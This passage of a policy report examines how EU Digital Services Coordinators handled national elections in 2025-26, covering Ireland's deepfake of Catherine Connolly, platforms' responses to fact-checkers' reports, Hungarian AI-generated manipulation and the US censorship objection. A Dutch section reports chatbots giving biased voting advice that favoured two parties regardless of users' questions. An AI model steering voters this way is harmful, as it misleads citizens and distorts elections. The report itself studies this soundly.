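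The reasoning is hard on researchers. The applicants lost because they took two months to respond, although X had taken seven months to refuse the first request. But the court accepted that it could hear the case in Berlin, where the research was taking place, even though X has its EU headquarters in Ireland. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, call this a significant partial victory. They set X strict deadlines for their next project, on the Hungarian election, and in February 2026 a higher Berlin court ordered the company to provide the data.

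Vetted researchers could not apply for non-public data until 29 October 2025, eight months after the German vote.

### An early assessment, and the Coordinator's figures

When Alvarado Rincón wrote the April 2025 brief, the organisation was still suing X and so was not a neutral observer of the company. However, most of the brief's criticism is of the regulators.

One complaint is that the Coordinator concentrated on the largest services and paid too little attention to smaller ones such as Telegram, which also carry a lot of political content. These smaller services have no systemic-risk duties and are outside the codes of conduct, so a Coordinator's help with incidents arguably matters more for them. The agency's list of meetings supports the criticism, as it shows none with Telegram between January and mid-July 2025. Rößner had tried to ask Müller about "not quite so large" platforms in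 the digital committee, but the session broke off before he could answer.

Alvarado Rincón also found no benchmarks in the Commission's election guidelines for judging whether a platform's measures had worked, and no accepted standard for deciding when online manipulation has compromised an election. The agency's activity report provides neither. It lists follow-up meetings with civil society groups and platforms in the weeks after the vote, but not their outcomes. However, German law prescribes most of the report's contents and does not require an evaluation of election work.

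The third concern was that Coordinators need enough staff and independence from political pressure. On staff, the agency's own figures bear this out.

| Bundesnetzagentur as Coordinator, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Specialist posts the government had estimated it would need | about 70 |
| Posts allocated | 34 |
| Posts filled at the end of the year | 30 |
| Complaints under Article 53 | 2,033 |
| Complaints forwarded to other Coordinators | 255 |
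| Of these, forwarded to Ireland | 237 |
| Formal requests to the Commission to assess a matter | 1 |
| Orders or fines it issued against companies | 0 |

These figures cover the whole year and every subject the DSA deals with, from online shopping to child protection. The agency does not report how many complaints concerned the election. It worked under a provisional budget for the first nine months of the year, including the entire campaign, and could not carry out some of its planned projects. The figures include no comparable information on independence.

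Even so, they show that the complaints procedure would be of little use in the last days before a vote. More than nine in ten of the forwarded complaints went to Ireland. Before sending a complaint abroad, the agency has to translate it into English and enter it by hand into the EU's exchange system. Its complaint form also states that the agency is not responsible for getting illegal content removed and that users should report such content to the platform.

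Müller's promise at the round table is harder to check. The agency made one formal request to the Commission under Article 65 in 2025, and the activity report does not identify the subject. It also sent the Commission information for many of its investigations, and that information may have included evidence from the campaign.

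## National elections after the toolkit's publication

The European Board for Digital Services says Coordinators have used the toolkit regularly since February 2025, but it does not name any country or election. A Coordinator could also hold a round table without using the toolkit. For most later elections, it is therefore possible to compare a Coordinator's work with the toolkit's advice, but not to show that the advice prompted the work. Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025 is the best documented.

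### Ireland's preparations

According to a US congressional report quoted by the Irish news site Gript, Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator and Coordinator, hosted a "Digital Services Act Election Roundtable" with the Commission and platforms before the vote. The meeting fits tool 1.3 of the toolkit. But according to the same report, the regulator and the Commission had also engaged with platforms before Ireland's 2024 parliamentary election, months before the toolkit came out. The Irish Coordinator then contributed to the toolkit, so it may be mainly Irish practice that influenced the toolkit.

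Coimisiún na Meán's *Online experiences negatively affect election candidates, according to our research* (2025) reports that almost 60% of the general election candidates the regulator surveyed, and nearly half of the local election candidates, experienced negative behaviour online during the 2024 campaigns. Such findings would be useful for the information pack that the toolkit suggests, but their use for that purpose is not documented.

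Ireland is also a favourable case. Meta and TikTok have their EU headquarters there, so its Coordinator has more contact with the companies than most others do.

### The Connolly deepfake

Late on Tuesday 21 October, after a televised election debate, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted what looked like a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. According to EDMO Ireland, the Irish hub of the European Digital Media Observatory, an AI-generated version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, had withdrawn, and an AI-generated Connolly confirmed it. A fake political correspondent then said that the election was off and that Heather Humphreys would become president by default.

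The video stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours and had almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares before Meta removed it, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). It also spread on X, which does not take part in the Rapid Response System. RTÉ reported in *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* that similar videos were still on YouTube on Wednesday morning. According to O'Brien and Culloty's *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (2026), YouTube quickly closed the account behind them once it received a report. The account had apparently been active since early September.

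Accounts differ on what prompted Meta to act. The Irish Times says Meta removed the Facebook account after the Irish Independent newspaper contacted it. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* says Meta removed the video after the Electoral Commission, which oversees Irish elections, raised concerns. Both accounts may be true. At a committee hearing covered by RTÉ, one speaker said his side had caught the video "within minutes of it appearing online" and that the system had worked with Meta. If so, the video stayed online for the rest of the night and part of the morning after it was found.

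Jeremy Godfrey, the executive chairperson of Coimisiún na Meán, told the same hearing that his office had also contacted the platforms. He said the office's role was to understand whether they had acted appropriately, not to ask them to take the video down. He added that it would evaluate the election and pass the results to the Commission. This reading of the office's role is cautious even compared with the toolkit, which allows a Coordinator to set up its own channel for urgent messages to platforms.

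Connolly complained to the Electoral Commission, which urged voters to treat online content with caution. Pinsent Masons' *Irish presidential deepfake row raises need for better persona protection rights* quotes an expert who saw a gap in the laws that protect people from misleading fakes. YouTube relied on its own rules, which forbid making a real person appear to say something they did not. Connolly won the election. The view counts don't show how many people believed the video, or how many had heard it was fake before watching it.

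### What platforms did with 177 reports

The Rapid Response System ran in Ireland from late September until 4 November. EDMO Ireland checked posts against each platform's own rules and reported those it thought broke them. O'Brien and Culloty count 177 reports, 87 of which led the platforms to remove, restrict or label a post or ban an account.

Forty-nine of the 177 were pictures of ballot papers, mostly spoilt ones, posted on polling day. Irish law forbids sharing such pictures until the polls close, and the platforms removed or blocked all of them. The last column excludes these pictures.

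| Platform | Reports | Acted on | Acted on, without ballot pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 37 | 22 (59%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| TikTok | 50 | 27 (54%) | 20 of 43 (47%) |
| YouTube | 29 | 14 (48%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Facebook | 54 | 24 (44%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| LinkedIn | 7 | 0 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 177 | 87 (49%) | 38 of 128 (30%) |

Instagram ranked first almost entirely because of ballot pictures. Every platform that received a report complied when the law was clear, but the two Meta services rarely acted when they had to interpret their own rules.

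Disinformation made up 85 of the reports, and the platforms acted on 13 of them. Five TikTok posts claimed that the Irish government had banned candidates from running. TikTok removed one and could not explain why it treated the other four differently. Six posts on Meta's services carried versions of a fabricated quotation attributed to a High Court judge. EDMO Ireland sent Meta a fact-check by TheJournal, Meta's own fact-checking partner in Ireland, but Meta still found no breach of its rules. Nine of the 13 disinformation posts reported to YouTube came from accounts that earned money from their videos.

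These percentages don't come from a random sample, because EDMO Ireland chose the posts. A platform that refused to act may also have applied its rules correctly. Most of the platforms' election rules concern false claims about where, how or whether people can vote, so they may not cover a far-fetched claim about the nomination process. TikTok's treatment of five near-identical posts is harder to justify.

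The platforms acted on 13 of 26 reports of AI-generated content. YouTube acted on eight of its nine, mostly by adding a label, and TikTok on five of ten. Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn acted on none of their seven. Meta did remove the Connolly video from Facebook, so the report that led to its removal evidently came by another route. YouTube's label disappears when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere, although the Commission's 2024 guidelines recommend labels that stay attached.

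TikTok took six hours on average to respond, Meta eight and LinkedIn about twenty. Meta's answer was usually no, except for the ballot pictures.

The platforms' preparation was also uneven. O'Brien and Culloty write that company representatives in the system's four online meetings often seemed unfamiliar with the election. EDMO Ireland had warned the companies about ballot pictures in advance, but they had no policy ready. One company did not explain its position on the campaign to spoil votes until five days after polling day. The representatives may not have been the staff who attended the Coordinator's round table, but if that meeting briefed the companies well, little of the briefing reached the people handling reports.

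The toolkit also advises Coordinators to monitor political advertising, for which they need the platforms' advertising archives, but these lost much of their material during the campaign. Google stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU on 22 September and Meta on 1 October, in response to the new EU regulation on political advertising. Google then deleted its archive of past political advertisements, and Meta removed the records of at least 83 Irish campaign advertisements. When one candidate withdrew, his entire advertising record disappeared from Meta's library. Meta blamed a technical error and restored the record.

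### Dutch chatbots and voting advice

The Netherlands voted on 29 October 2025, five days after Ireland. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority, describes a comparison of four well-known chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online guides that match voters' opinions with party positions. The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. The choice often had little to do with what the user asked. Eight days before the vote, the authority called the chatbots' advice "unreliable and clearly biased", according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025).

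The two parties are political opponents, so the chatbots' answers did not favour one political side. They harmed all the other parties and voters whose views would have matched one of those parties.

It is uncertain how many people took such advice. *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI for election* (2025), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, reports on a survey of over 1,000 people. In it, 10% said they were likely to ask an AI tool about parties, candidates or election issues, and 13% were unsure. AlgoSoc extrapolated this to 1.8 million citizens, which seems to be 10% of the whole population, including children. Ten percent of the roughly 13 million people who could vote would be about 1.3 million. Respondents reported only their intentions, so the number who actually asked an AI tool may differ.

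None of the toolkit's incident tools fits this problem. A chatbot's answer appears only in one person's conversation and may differ for the next person, so fact-checkers have no post to flag. Researchers who monitor public posts miss it too. HEIO Consortium's *Hybrid Election Integrity Observatory* (2026), for instance, covers the same campaign through cross-platform social media monitoring, field investigations and help from journalists, all aimed at interference operations. Finding the chatbots' bias required asking them the same kinds of question many times and counting the answers.

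The Dutch data protection authority, which issued the warning about chatbots, is not the country's Digital Services Coordinator. The Coordinator could have published a similar warning under the toolkit's advice on voter information. However, neither it nor the Commission could have invoked the Digital Services Act's systemic-risk duties, because in October 2025 those duties did not apply to any standalone chatbot. They will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

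### Poland, Hungary and the smaller votes of 2026

Poland held its presidential election in May and June 2025 without a Digital Services Coordinator. CEE Digital Democracy Watch, a civil society group, named this as a central concern before the vote because it left enforcement to the Commission alone. This made no legal difference for the systemic-risk duties, but Poland had no authority to invite the platforms, take complaints and send evidence to Brussels. Poland was already late in April 2024, when it was one of six member states sent infringement letters, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Coordinators*.

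The Rapid Response System ran in Poland even though the country had no Coordinator. Since platforms and fact-checkers can evidently use the system without one, it is harder to credit Coordinators with its results in other countries.

Hungary's election in April 2026 had far more AI-generated manipulation than Ireland's. Cesarini (2026), in *Four General Elections, Four Information Battlegrounds*, describes hundreds of widely viewed, coordinated TikTok accounts, all created in March 2026, that used AI-generated characters. One character was an avatar of the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, portrayed as having taken a truth serum. Much of the other material was cruder, such as real footage with altered subtitles or sound. Accounts reappeared after TikTok removed them, and advertisers used intermediary pages to get around Meta's ban on political ads. Russian networks also took part, including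 Storm-1516, which Germany had blamed for fakes in its own election.

Much of the domestic material came from networks close to Fidesz, then the governing party. The toolkit relies on the Coordinator to bring state authorities together against manipulation, which is a weaker safeguard when the manipulation favours the government. Magyar still won the election. Cesarini covers the manipulators and the platforms but not what Hungary's Coordinator did, so the election is better evidence of the size of the task than of how well the tools work.

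Three smaller votes that spring tested particular parts of the toolkit.

- **Bulgaria:** Researchers found nearly 49,000 posts in 42 coordinated channels on Telegram, the service that the German Coordinator's critics had accused it of neglecting.
- **Cyprus:** Five anonymous operations ran more than 450 political advertisements in the final weeks, and one of them spread invented polling figures just before the vote. MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the Rapid Response System for the 2026 Cyprus parliamentary* elections found gaps between the platforms' advertising rules and what they enforced.
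- **Malta:** The prime minister called a snap election on 27 April for 30 May. MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the rapid response system during Malta's 2026 general elections* recounts how its Maltese team had to join the system at short notice. During the campaign, Facebook took down the page of an opposition-owned news outlet after a wave of coordinated complaints, and restored it after direct contact with Meta.

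### Comparisons across countries

Democracy Reporting International monitored digital threats in six national elections between 2023 and 2025: one each in Spain, Austria, Romania and Germany, and two in Poland, with Romania's annulled and repeated votes counted together. Only Poland's second election and Romania's repeat vote of May 2025 came late enough for Coordinators to use the published toolkit, and much less is documented about the Romanian Coordinator's work than about Ireland's. The organisation notes that major American platforms, X most of all, scaled back their work on authenticity and transparency after Donald Trump's re-election in 2024. This would confound a comparison of earlier and later votes, because results could have worsened even if the toolkit was useful.

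MedDMO, the observatory's hub for Greece, Cyprus and Malta, surveyed 14 Coordinators between 3 June and 15 July 2026 for *DSA implementation in practice* (2026). The survey, which MedDMO calls exploratory, reached about half of the EU's Coordinators and asked for their views on how the DSA is taking shape in national institutions, not only at elections. Regulators can report reliably on their staffing and contacts, but they are less able to judge whether those contacts changed what a platform did.

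Even good monitoring may not help the Commission build a case. EU DisinfoLab (2025), a Brussels-based research organisation, reviewed twelve incident alerts from election monitoring in four countries to identify what further evidence they needed for use in DSA proceedings. A Coordinator that sends the Commission an evaluation, as Godfrey promised, also has to consider what evidence is missing. Under Articles 34 and 35, the Commission has to show that a platform handled the wider risk inadequately, which it cannot do just by showing that the platform carried one deepfake.

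### The free-speech objection

In February 2026 the Republican-majority US House Judiciary Committee published an interim report accusing the Commission of a ten-year campaign to censor the internet worldwide. The report drew on thousands of documents obtained by subpoena from technology companies. A German translation, *Die Bedrohung durch ausländische Zensur, Teil II* (2026), also appears in a minority report in the Austrian parliament.

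The argument holds even if no official orders a post deleted. The Commission can impose heavy fines on a company that does too little to reduce a risk, and the law does not specify how much is enough. When officials raise a concern at a meeting, the company therefore has good reason to guess what they want and to remove too much rather than too little. The decision is formally the company's own, so a user whose lawful post is removed may have no government order to challenge. Most large platforms apply one set of rules worldwide, so a change made to satisfy the Commission also affects what Americans can post.

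The committee has documents that support parts of this. In e-mails from June 2023, Google employees wrote that they had no real choice about joining the EU's nominally voluntary initiatives, and that the agendas were set under strong pressure from the Commission. Subgroups under the disinformation code, including one on elections, met more than 90 times between late 2022 and 2024. In one document, TikTok said it made changes to its worldwide rules in 2024 mainly to comply with the DSA. The new rules covered, among other things, misinformation that undermines public trust and media reports taken out of context. A moderator could apply either rule to ordinary political argument.

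The objection applies most directly to the toolkit's round tables. According to the committee's report, as quoted by Gript, the Commission told platforms at the Irish round table that the election guidelines required "measures to be taken" before the vote. The committee also complains in the report that officials asked platforms to cooperate with "left-wing NGOs and biased fact-checkers". "Required" overstates the force of the guidelines, although Article 35 does require some effective measures. The critics distrust such meetings because the Commission attends, but its presence also makes them more useful to a Coordinator, as X's attendance in Germany suggested.

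The official replies are only partly convincing. The Commission calls its draft revision of the guidelines content-neutral, but neutral wording doesn't rule out pressure in a meeting. Before Hungary's election, a Commission spokesman described the Rapid Response System as voluntary, Gript reported, but the Google e-mails conflict with that description for the code's earlier meetings. The toolkit correctly states that Coordinators do not enforce the systemic-risk duties, and Godfrey kept to that in the Connolly case, but this is less reassuring when the authority that does enforce them attends the same meetings.

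A better answer is that platforms took no action on 90 of EDMO Ireland's 177 reports, including 72 of the 85 about disinformation. Quaritsch also points out that the Trump administration has threatened trade retaliation if the EU fines American platforms, which may give platforms more reason to resist than before. But refusals to act on single posts do not answer the complaint about the rules themselves. If the Commission's pressure shaped a platform's rules, a fact-checker who reports a breach of them is relying on that pressure too.

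The day before Hungary's election, the committee sent a letter accusing the Rapid Response System of censoring supporters of the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. Cesarini says the accusation is wrong, but he is not neutral, because he chairs the executive board of the European Digital Media Observatory, whose hubs report posts through the system.

The documents show that some company employees felt unable to refuse the Commission, and that TikTok changed its rules with the DSA in mind. Companies are supposed to change their practices when a law applies to them, so TikTok's change proves little until someone shows which lawful posts the new rules removed. The Google e-mails are also about the Commission and predate the toolkit by more than a year and a half. The warning quoted from the Irish round table is a general demand for measures and does not mention any post, candidate or party that the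 platforms should act against.
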